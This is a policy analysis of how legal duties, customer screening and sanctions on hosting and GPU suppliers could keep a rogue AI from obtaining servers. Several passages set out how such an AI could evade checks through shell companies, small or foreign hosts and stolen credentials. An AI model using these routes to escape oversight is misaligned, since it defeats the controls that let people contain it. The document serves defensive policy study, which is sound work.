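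In March 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* that a provider is contributorily liable for a user's copyright infringement only if it intended customers to use the service for infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. Cox had done neither, and continuing to serve known infringers is not enough on its own. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but wrote separately that other forms of secondary liability should remain available (AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026)).

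According to the music companies, Cox knew about the infringement and served the customers anyway, which would make it a willing supplier. So a supplier can be willing, in the sense that matters for isolating a rogue AI, without being liable to the victims. Bulletproof hosts are in a weaker legal position. MaxiDed, for example, listed the kinds of abuse it allowed on each server, which looks much more like inducement or a tailored service than what Cox did.

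Neither ruling settles whether a host that knew it was serving a rogue AI would be liable. The rulings interpret an anti-terrorism statute and copyright law, and a victim might sue for ordinary negligence instead. Congress could also create a duty to check, with its own penalty. But a lawyer who read both cases would probably advise the host that continuing to serve the AI is fairly safe until Congress creates such a duty.

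European Union law gives more weight to what a supplier knows. The Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal material its customers store, unless the host learns of the material and fails to act quickly. National law then determines whether the host is liable. Hosts therefore have a reason to read abuse reports but not to search for illegal material themselves, and the Act forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor.

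### When third parties make good gatekeepers

If courts won't create a duty to check, legislators have to decide whether one is worthwhile. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out four conditions in *Gatekeepers* (1986) for making third parties responsible for preventing other people's wrongdoing:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers don't deter it.
2. Third parties lack sufficient private incentives to prevent it.
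3. They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

A rogue AI meets the condition about deterrence almost by definition, because nobody can imprison it and a fine matters to it only if it holds money that someone can seize. Suppliers' private incentives to check are weak too, as in Varian's model. They are stronger when the customer steals from the supplier, as when Funnull didn't pay Amazon for its servers.

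A gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense must be able to stop misconduct by withholding its cooperation. One host among hundreds can't do this, because the AI can switch to another. Large GPU providers come closer, because fewer companies can run the biggest models. Payment firms might also qualify, but only where the AI can't use cryptocurrency instead.

Kraakman also distinguished bouncers, who turn wrongdoers away, from chaperones, who monitor an ongoing relationship. A chip seller is mostly a bouncer. A host can be both, which makes it a better candidate for legal duties than if it could only check customers at sign-up.

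### How much care is worth its cost

The usual starting point for measuring reasonable care is *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner should have taken a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. When a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the reduction it achieves.

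Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a host with 100,000 sign-ups a year is considering a document check. The check costs $5 per customer, or $500,000 a year. It also wrongly refuses 1% of customers, who would each have brought in $100 of profit, so the host loses another $100,000. The burden is therefore $600,000 a year. The table shows the expected harm the check prevents each year if it halves the chance that the host supplies a rogue AI that goes on to do serious harm.

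| Chance of supplying such an AI in a year, without the check | If the harm is $10 million | If the harm is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50 | $50,000 |

The check is worth its cost in only one of the four cases. Nobody has data to show which row is right, and estimates of the harm could differ by more than the thousandfold gap between the columns. A jury would have little to judge by except what other hosts do, which is a poor guide if they are all careless.

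Checking fewer customers is easier to justify. If the host checked only the 2,000 customers who wanted several GPUs, it might spend $10,000 on checks and lose $20,000 from refusals, even if each of those customers was worth ten times as much as an ordinary one. An expected harm of $50,000 would justify that $30,000 cost, provided that most of the danger came from this group.

Liability also deters carelessness less when the harm exceeds what the host can pay. Suppose the one-in-1,000 chance and the $10 billion harm are right, but the host's assets are worth only $50 million. Even if it were certain to lose in court, its expected liability without the check would be at most $50,000 a year, while the check would cost $600,000 a year. The host would therefore save money by not installing the check, although society would gain $5 million a year from it. Insurance would help only if the law required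 enough coverage and insurers based premiums on the checks a host made.

The victims are also strangers to the host. They may never learn which company rented out the server, and the host could argue that the AI would have found another one anyway. In the model with 200 hosts and a 5% miss rate, that argument is nearly correct. If one host cut its miss rate to 0.1%, the AI's chance of getting a server from at least one host would fall by about two in a million. If all 200 did, the chance would fall from almost 100% to 18%. A court that applied the Hand formula to each host separately could find that none of them needed to improve its screening.

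The argument is weaker when the harm depends on how many servers the AI holds, because each host then contributes a share of it. Even so, rare and enormous harm to strangers is the classic case for regulating in advance. The economist Steven Shavell argued for such regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), because harm can exceed a firm's assets and wrongdoers may never be sued.

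### Customer checks for cloud companies

Egan and Heim proposed the best-known design for such regulation in 2023. Their KYC scheme would apply above a threshold of computing power, initially about the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. They set the threshold high so that the burden would fall on a few customers and on providers able to bear it. Providers would verify customers above the threshold and their beneficial owners, watch for changes in use, and report customers who fit a high-risk profile.

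In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider a rogue AI that behaves like a computer worm, seeking more computing to copy itself. They recommend making sure that whoever obtains computing is a legitimate legal entity. A shell company would pass that test, and a small agent would not be checked because it would fall below the scheme's threshold. The dollar-an-hour system that Qu and colleagues cite would need about 5,700 years to spend $50 million. Egan and Heim focused mainly on the development of advanced models and left the computing used to run them for later work.

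They also note that American banks had to report certain transactions from 1972, but regulators did not enforce this and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal was broader. It had no minimum size for customer identification and included free trials. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, a provider would have to:

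- record every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account;
- verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control or own at least 25%;
- keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used;
- certify its programme every year and report how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer.

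That last item would have produced some of the first official figures on how well cloud checks work, although it would have counted only failures providers noticed. Intentional violations could have led to criminal penalties, while unintentional ones would more probably have led to civil penalties.

The proposal has not become law. The consultation closed on April 29, 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later step. The proposal rested on two executive orders, and the president has since revoked the 2023 one, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). That order had called for reports on foreign customers training large AI models and for identity checks by foreign resellers. A similar notice in the Federal Register (2026) still listed the 2021 order on verifying foreign customers, so the department could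 probably revive the part of the proposal based on that order.

Critics doubted that customer checks would catch capable opponents. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that used valid accounts, and warned that the checks could divert staff from finding actual attacks. The AI agents that used other customers' credentials in 2026 support the point about valid accounts. That point is a weaker objection to checking new customers, because those checks were never meant to stop the use of stolen credentials.

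The newest rule regulates cloud computing through chip exports. Since November 19, 2026, a company has needed a licence to export advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing to companies based in, or owned from, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such companies after the chips are delivered.

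Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of speed that takes numerical precision into account. That is about 760 H100 chips. The rule combines the performance of linked data centres that work as one, which should make it harder to stay under the threshold by dividing a large customer's computing among several sites. An AI using eight H100s would reach about 1% of the threshold.

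India has gone much further. In 2022 its computer security agency, CERT-In, required data centres, cloud companies and firms that rent out virtual servers to record each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, along with the customer's ownership and purpose, and to keep these records for at least five years. The directions set no minimum size and do not exempt Indian customers. The EU's main laws on hosting contain no comparable duty for cloud companies, although the Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to identify their traders, and a 2022 cybersecurity directive requires domain registries and registrars to verify registration data.

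### A small American customer

A rogue AI might well appear as a small domestic company, such as the bookkeeping firm in the earlier example. Suppose that firm is American, has an American director and rents one server.

| Rule or proposal | Would it require anyone to verify who owns the firm? |
|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | No, because the firm uses too little computing |
| Commerce Department's 2024 proposal | No, the host would only record the firm's details |
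| November 2026 chip rule | No, it concerns large amounts of computing for certain foreign companies |
| US sanctions | Not directly, though serving a sanctioned owner is an offence |
| US bank rules | Yes, when the firm opens a bank account |
| India's directions | Ownership recorded if the host is covered by them |

The American proposals focus on foreigners because their legal basis is a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Under the 2024 proposal, a host would verify an American customer's account only if a foreign beneficial owner joined it or the customer resold part of it to a foreigner. The government asked for comments on whether unverified customer details would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

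The bank is therefore the only supplier in this example that must verify the firm's owners, and its duty is becoming lighter in one respect. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November proposal to make permanent an exemption that spares banks from collecting ownership details again whenever an existing company customer opens another account. WilmerHale welcomes the proposal because it thinks asking again has little value and annoys customers. That is probably right for most companies. But when a company has quietly changed hands, as Funnull's predecessor did, a new account was one of the few occasions when the bank would have had to ask who owned it.

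Hosts that wanted to check ownership themselves would get limited help from official registers. The United States began collecting beneficial owners' names in 2024, in a database closed to the public, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting. Britain's register is public, and its officials began requiring directors and owners to verify their identities in November 2025, which should prevent entries under obviously false names. The EU's highest court struck down general public access to ownership registers in 2022 on privacy grounds, and a 2024 law limits access to people with a legitimate interest.

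A verified register would still record only people. The 2024 proposal also defined a beneficial owner as an individual, meaning a natural person. If an AI made all the firm's decisions, a truthful form might list the director, who owns the shares, and leave out the AI. Legislators could fix this by requiring companies to disclose when an AI system has authority over their accounts, but this would depend on the director answering honestly.

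### Small hosts and displaced customers

Rules that apply only to large providers give bad customers a reason to move to small ones. Legislators are tempted to exempt small firms because much of the compliance cost is fixed. A programme that costs $300,000 a year adds 30 cents per customer for a host with a million customers and $150 for a host with 2,000.

In the model's earlier example, an AI makes ten applications a day and holds 90 servers at a 30% miss rate. Suppose eight of the ten go to large hosts, and a new law cuts the miss rate there to 5%. The total falls to 30 servers if the AI keeps applying to the same hosts, but returns to 90 if it switches entirely to small, exempt hosts. Limited capacity at small hosts would reduce this effect, especially for GPUs.

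Customers can also go abroad. Companies commenting on an early version of the US plan warned that foreign customers would switch to foreign providers. The 2024 proposal left out American providers' foreign subsidiaries. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the customer identification requirement but wanted allies to adopt matching rules before the US began monitoring AI training. Suppliers may move too. After India issued its directions, several companies selling virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet address, removed their servers from the country.

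One reply is a safe harbour, which protects a firm from liability or from detailed rules if it follows an approved programme. The 2024 proposal would have exempted providers that had good practices for deterring abuse, and i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, wanted the government to develop industry-vetted programmes of this kind before imposing anything else. With a safe harbour, a small host knows exactly what it has to do, which it can't work out from the Hand formula. But a safe harbour could protect a host that completed the listed checks and then ignored obvious trouble, so protection should also depend on how the host responds to later reports of abuse.

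Shared screening would reduce the cost. If small hosts bought checks from a common service and their miss rate fell to 10%, the AI in the example would hold at most 30 servers, even if it sent all its applications to small hosts. The 2024 proposal allowed a simple version of this, in which American resellers could adopt their provider's identification programme. Egan and Heim also want providers to share information about customers who divide their work among several companies. They recommend official guidance because competitors who exchange such information may worry about antitrust law. However, a shared service would bring back the risk that every host makes the same mistake at once.

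Resellers also need their own duties. The 2024 proposal treated American resellers as providers. A provider could keep a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identification programme, and had to end the relationship within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller wasn't running one. The government estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 American firms. The upper figure included every telecommunications reseller in the country, 99% of which had 500 employees or fewer. i2Coalition objected that the definition of a provider ignored which companies have access to customer information.

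Even a well-drafted duty on resellers applies only to firms that admit to reselling, and most of MaxiDed's merchants apparently didn't. To find such merchants, a host would have to monitor its customers and notice when one customer's servers were doing work for many unrelated people.

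## Better screening compared with sanctions on willing suppliers

A government that wanted to isolate rogue AIs could focus on making ordinary suppliers check their customers, or on punishing suppliers willing to serve anyone. Nobody has tried either policy on a rogue AI, but governments have used both against ordinary crime for years, and researchers have measured some of the results.

| | Better screening | Sanctions and takedowns |
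|---|---|---|
| What it changes | How often ordinary suppliers accept a bad customer, and how long they keep it | How many willing suppliers stay in business, and at what cost |
| Whom it affects directly | Negligent suppliers and some unwitting ones | Willing suppliers and firms that deal with them |
| How fast it works | Years for a new law, days for a warning about one customer | Hours for a seizure, after months or years of investigation |
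| Who bears the cost | Suppliers and their honest customers | Mostly governments, plus any honest customers of the host |

### The McColo disconnection

In 2008 McColo, a hosting company in California, rented servers to the people controlling six major botnets, networks of hijacked computers that were sending spam. Complaints had achieved nothing. In November the two companies that connected McColo to the internet saw the findings of a Washington Post investigation, and both withdrew their service, as Clayton (2009) recounts in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*

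Spamhaus measured a fall of about 60% in attempts to deliver spam. Other reported falls ranged from 5% to 90%, probably in part because some organisations counted only the spam that had got past their first filters. The disconnection probably caused the fall, because when McColo briefly reconnected through another company, Telia, the botnets started sending again until Telia cancelled the connection a few hours later.

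Spam returned to its old volume by the second half of March 2009, about four months after the disconnection, according to Google's data (Hines 2009, *Google: Spam Keeps on Trucking*). If the recovery was steady, the disconnection prevented roughly a tenth of a year's spam. Google's staff suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets and holding back some capacity to avoid exposing another host (eWeek).

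Two ordinary suppliers stopped serving McColo once they had evidence, although no authority had punished it. The case therefore supports warning ordinary suppliers at least as much as pursuing willing ones.

### Police action against sellers of attacks

Some websites sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied two rounds of police action against these sites. In December 2022 police seized the web addresses of 48 large sellers, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five came back, half of them within 19 hours. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% but recovered within about six weeks. The seizures may have caused only part of that fall, because attacks often decline around Christmas.

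In May 2023 police seized the addresses of 11 sellers, including nine from the first round. All 11 returned, typically within two days, and the number of attacks did not clearly change. A seller that lost one day in December was offline for less than 1% of the time between the two rounds.

The seizures hurt sellers more than these figures suggest. The replacement sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals, and 23 of the first 48 sellers never came back. But attacks recovered, so many customers presumably found other sellers or other methods. About a quarter of visitors to seized sites tried more than one, which suggests they already knew of alternatives. Two large sellers, which accounted for over half of the attacks sellers reported, survived both rounds.

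*Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post on the Light Blue Touchpaper blog, argues that it would be a success if only committed criminals still used booter services. That makes sense when many buyers are teenagers who give up easily. But a rogue AI that needed a server to keep running would probably be one of the committed customers.

### What sanctioned hosts did next

Governments often sanction a host when its owners live in a country that won't extradite them. Sanctions freeze the host's assets and bar business with it. In 2025 several governments sanctioned bulletproof hosts.

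Australia, Britain and the United States sanctioned the Russian hosting provider Zservers in February 2025, and Dutch police seized 127 of its servers. The operator then announced that it would take no new orders but would keep serving existing customers, according to Intel 471's *Zservers* (2025). A month later its website was still online. A rogue AI looking for its first server would have had to find another provider, but one that was already a customer might have been able to keep its service.

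The United States sanctioned the hosting company Aeza on July 1, 2025. Recorded Future (2025) observed that within 24 hours Aeza began moving internet addresses to a Serbian company that had not existed before the announcement. Silent Push traced other addresses to a new network that already held more than 2,100. By July 3 a British company called Hypercore was also running infrastructure linked to Aeza. The United States sanctioned Hypercore as a front company in November, four and a half months later (Associated Press, *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations*, 2025). According to Vejnbender's *From Darknet to Disinfo* (2025), Aeza was still operating in December and the European Union had not sanctioned it.

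The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the hosting company Media Land in November 2025. Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* found its network active during a week in late January, with about 2,000 addresses. The report gives no figure from before the sanctions, so it can't show how much business the company had lost.

The European Union sanctioned the hosting company Stark Industries in May 2025, but the plan had leaked to the press 12 days earlier. Stark had begun moving its Russian IP addresses to another company in April, and its parent company rebranded nine days after the sanctions. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) judges the sanctions "largely ineffective".

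The sanctions did lead to a raid in May 2026, when Dutch investigators arrested the two men behind Stark's successor on suspicion of breaking sanctions law and seized more than 800 servers. Customers received a message saying their data was permanently lost (KrebsOnSecurity (2026)). One of the men, Andrey Nesterenko, denies any intention to evade sanctions. ELLIO's *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* reports that about a third of the address ranges ELLIO had recently seen the network use went offline after the raid, but the network kept probing other people's computers at its usual daily rate.

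A seizure like that could do more harm to a rogue AI than to a phishing gang, because it might destroy the AI's only copy of its memory or weights. An AI with copies elsewhere would lose only some of its capacity.

### What happened to the hosts' customers

Media Land's operator, Alexander Volosovik, ran a hosting service under the name yalishanda. Intel 471 counted at least 2,240 customer domains still using it in April 2026, five months after the sanctions. Then the service broke down and Volosovik disappeared from the criminal forums. A Russian court had put him under house arrest in a payment fraud case, so the sanctions may have had nothing to do with either event.

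In June, 1,439 of those domains were still active, and 1,156 of them still used machines that Intel 471 had linked to the service. More than half of the original domains had stayed with a host whose owner had vanished. The other 801 were inactive, but many would have closed anyway because phishing sites are short-lived.

Some customers moved to ordinary companies. Cloudflare received 84 of the domains, and others went to Amazon and DigitalOcean. A man who had apparently resold Volosovik's service set up his own and advertised better reliability for the same price.

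Sanctions did drive customers away from Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't trace it. Its software runs on blockchains and kept working after the United States sanctioned it in August 2022, but use fell sharply and had not recovered months after the sanctions ended in March 2025 (*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, 2025). Many of its users probably had lawful business that they didn't want to put at risk. A rogue AI would have no such reason to leave a sanctioned host, unless its other suppliers refused money or traffic from that host.

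### The record of anti-money-laundering rules

Banks provide the longest test of compulsory screening. Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates that decades of rules have affected less than 0.1% of criminal finances. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) gives the underlying figures: authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

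Pol acknowledges that the data are poor and the findings can't be definitive. The total laundered is especially uncertain. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* cites an older estimate, which implies that criminals launder between $800 billion and $2 trillion a year. On that basis the share would be 0.15% to 0.4%. Europol's figure for Europe in 2016 was higher, at 1.1% (interest.co.nz). All of these shares are tiny, so it hardly matters which is right.

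A more serious objection is that Pol's estimate counts only the money that authorities seize. It leaves out criminals who decide not to open an account because of a bank's checks. Hosts' checks would look equally useless if we counted only the rogue AIs they caught and ignored those that the checks kept from getting a server.

More recently, researchers have looked for wider effects and mostly haven't found them. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. Reuter called the results of the global effort "somewhere between disappointing and wretched" (Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*). Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, also conclude that the system is expensive and seems far from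 effective, though they stress how hard it is to measure. Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter, because those that follow the rules closely tend to have less crime but are also richer, as Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) point out.

Nazzari and Reuter did find that the anti-money-laundering system has one clear benefit, which is helping investigators. Banks' reports often add details to cases against drug traffickers and people smugglers, or confirm what the police already suspected (Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025)). Once someone has found a rogue AI, hosts' customer records could help in the same way by showing which other accounts it held.

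The rules also harm innocent people. Banks commonly avoid risk by cutting ties with whole countries, and South Sudan has had trouble getting international finance as a result. Hosts under similar pressure might refuse every customer from certain countries, or every small company that uses an agent. That would shut out many honest customers and would not stop an AI that used an American shell company.

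This record gives reason to doubt that a legal duty alone would lower hosts' miss rates much. It is weaker evidence that checks can't work, because Nazzari and Reuter blame the failure partly on banks that didn't carry out the checks and regulators who didn't force them to. In the shell-company experiments, several countries that licensed and audited the firms had nearly perfect results.

### Would ordinary suppliers cooperate?

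Supporters of putting screening first can point out that ordinary firms own most of the machines. Even willing hosts often depend on those firms, as MaxiDed did. Leaked screenshots suggest that the operator of Zservers resold machines from several legitimate hosting companies. Volosovik's service used 19 hosting providers. One forum user dismissed Zservers as a reseller that a data centre could shut down whenever the police asked.

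Ordinary firms have also cooperated once they knew what their customers were doing. McColo's connectivity providers did so, and in 2022 Cloudflare and the domain registrar Namecheap helped police take the attack sellers offline. The British host DataCamp ended its contract with Aeza in 2024, soon after Qurium published a report on a Russian disinformation campaign that used Aeza's servers.

But the German firm aurologic took DataCamp's place in connecting Aeza to the internet, and it still carried about half of Aeza's address ranges in late 2025, after the American and British sanctions. Its chief executive has argued that the sanctioned Russian company was not its contractual customer, that there was little abuse, and that aurologic followed German law. As with the email providers in the PyPI case, the customer needed only one lenient supplier.

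These firms also acted on evidence about a particular customer, which a check at sign-up might never have found. Their cooperation therefore supports warnings and monitoring more than it supports asking customers for more information at sign-up.

### Does punishment make other suppliers careful?

The main argument for putting sanctions first is that better checks at other suppliers don't affect a host that wants the business. Aeza and Media Land illustrate this, but they also show that such a host can keep running under sanctions, so the argument depends on deterrence.

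Some evidence suggests that punishment deters small operators. Two of the attack sellers that never returned said openly that they were giving up, and a message on one seller's channel described the income as risky and unsustainable. In mid-2025 ccweb, another long-established bulletproof host, stopped selling to the public. Intel 471 could not confirm why, but it expects other hosts to start accepting customers only by referral. A referral-only host would still be a willing supplier, but a rogue AI with no criminal contacts might be unable to become a customer.

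Large firms seem harder to deter. Almost every big American and western European bank has paid fines over money laundering, and in many cases the violations involved the board of directors. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties (The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026)). Such fines appear to have either no effect on banks' share prices or a positive one. Investors may have expected something worse, but fines that don't lower a bank's share price are unlikely to deter other banks.

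The difference may be that the attack sellers risked prison while the banks mostly paid fines. If so, prosecuting the people who run a willing host would deter others more than fining the company. Prosecution would also take longer, and it wouldn't work where the authorities can't reach those people.

### Access that nobody sold

Neither better screening nor sanctions does much about stolen passwords, open applications or hijacked devices, which gave AI agents most of their access in the 2026 incidents. Critics could fairly conclude that both sides are focusing on the wrong problem.

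Criminals often use rented servers to hijack other machines. ELLIO watched customers of Stark's successor search for exposed devices and try to install malware on them. When McColo went offline, the hijacked computers stayed infected but stopped sending spam because nobody could send them commands. Closing a rented server can therefore disable machines that no supplier agreed to provide.

That only works while the hijacked machines depend on a central server. An AI running entirely on those machines would not need one. The critics are right about that case and about leaked credentials, where the remedy is better security.

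### How the two policies depend on each other

A sanctions list contains names, so its usefulness depends on how well suppliers can recognise who is behind a new name. Hypercore was not on the list in July 2025. A supplier that asked who owned Hypercore, where its addresses came from and why it was only days old would have had a better chance of identifying who was behind it.

Sanctions can also push bad customers towards ordinary suppliers. Intel 471 points out that the customers who moved from Volosovik's service to Cloudflare were risking detection. Their move is an improvement only if Cloudflare finds them. In the simple model, too, sanctions removed far more servers when ordinary suppliers already screened well.

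Sanctions can also make warnings harder to ignore. A company like aurologic can keep serving a customer with a bad reputation as long as the law allows it. If the European Union had sanctioned Aeza, continuing to serve it could have been a crime, as the Dutch arrests suggest. The threat matters most for firms that already know about a customer but won't act until somebody forces them to.

RIPE NCC, which registers internet addresses in Europe, is a supplier that has received little attention. Aeza and Stark kept operating by moving their addresses to new companies in its register, and Recorded Future argues that sanctions will stay ineffective unless RIPE NCC intervenes. There are thousands of hosts but only one such registry for the region, so a short delay before a newly formed company could receive a large block of addresses might achieve more than another round of sanctions. The delay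 would inconvenience some honest start-ups, and it would not directly affect a rogue AI that rented a single server, because such a customer uses its host's addresses.

### Warnings and faster shutdown

The sanctions cases suggest that information moved too slowly. Recorded Future noticed Aeza's first transfer within a day and Hypercore within two days. If the companies connecting Aeza to the internet had received those findings at once, those willing to act could have done so in July instead of waiting for a new list in November.

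Alongside the Media Land sanctions, American agencies published a guide to help internet providers deal with bulletproof hosts (The Record). But general advice goes out of date quickly when a host can change its name overnight. Suppliers would need technical details like those the FBI published about Funnull, but regularly updated with the host's new companies and addresses.

Closing accounts quickly won't be enough if customers can return just as quickly, as the attack sellers did. To slow their return, a host that closes an account should also pass on whatever would help others recognise the customer, such as a payment method, a company director or a signing key. Merchant accounts were effective targets because a seller needed days or weeks to replace one.

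A supplier may also dispute that it was warned. MIRhosting, which Nesterenko runs, maintains that it had received no complaints before the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant linked its network to attacks on Danish government sites. After the newspaper's report, MIRhosting paused its service to Stark's successor. If every warning went through a channel that recorded when it arrived, a court could tell whether a supplier never knew about the problem or knew and did nothing.

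Warnings also can't begin until someone has found the rogue AI at least once. If nobody complains about its work, then a host doing its own monitoring, a bank, or the developer that lost the model would probably have to discover it first.

### Which policy to put first

On this evidence, screening deserves more effort than sanctions, provided it includes watching accounts after sign-up and acting on warnings. Stricter identity checks alone have a poor record in banking, and sanctions alone have mostly led willing hosts to change their names. Spam fell by about 60% when two ordinary companies acted on good information, and attacks fell by 20% to 40% after the first police seizures, but neither fall lasted more than about four months.

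A sensible programme would start with shared warnings and a deadline for responding to them. It would add ownership checks for customers who want a lot of computing, because these customers are fewer and each could do more harm. It would use sanctions and prosecution mainly against suppliers that keep serving a customer after a documented warning, since their knowledge is easiest to prove. The same would apply to companies that connect willing hosts to the internet.

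Putting screening before sanctions makes sense only if ordinary suppliers hold most of the capacity a rogue AI could use. This is well supported for cheap servers but less certain for GPUs. If one willing company had thousands of spare GPUs, closing it should come first, even if the effect lasted only a few months, because an AI running a large model would struggle to replace them quickly.

It also depends on suppliers responding to warnings. If most of them behaved like the DNA firms that shipped orders they had recognised, warnings would achieve little without penalties, and enforcement would have to come first. All of this assumes an AI that needs many servers or has to run on them for a long time. For a model that could cause a catastrophe from a single machine within days, neither policy is fast or complete enough, and the priority would be to stop anyone from stealing the model.
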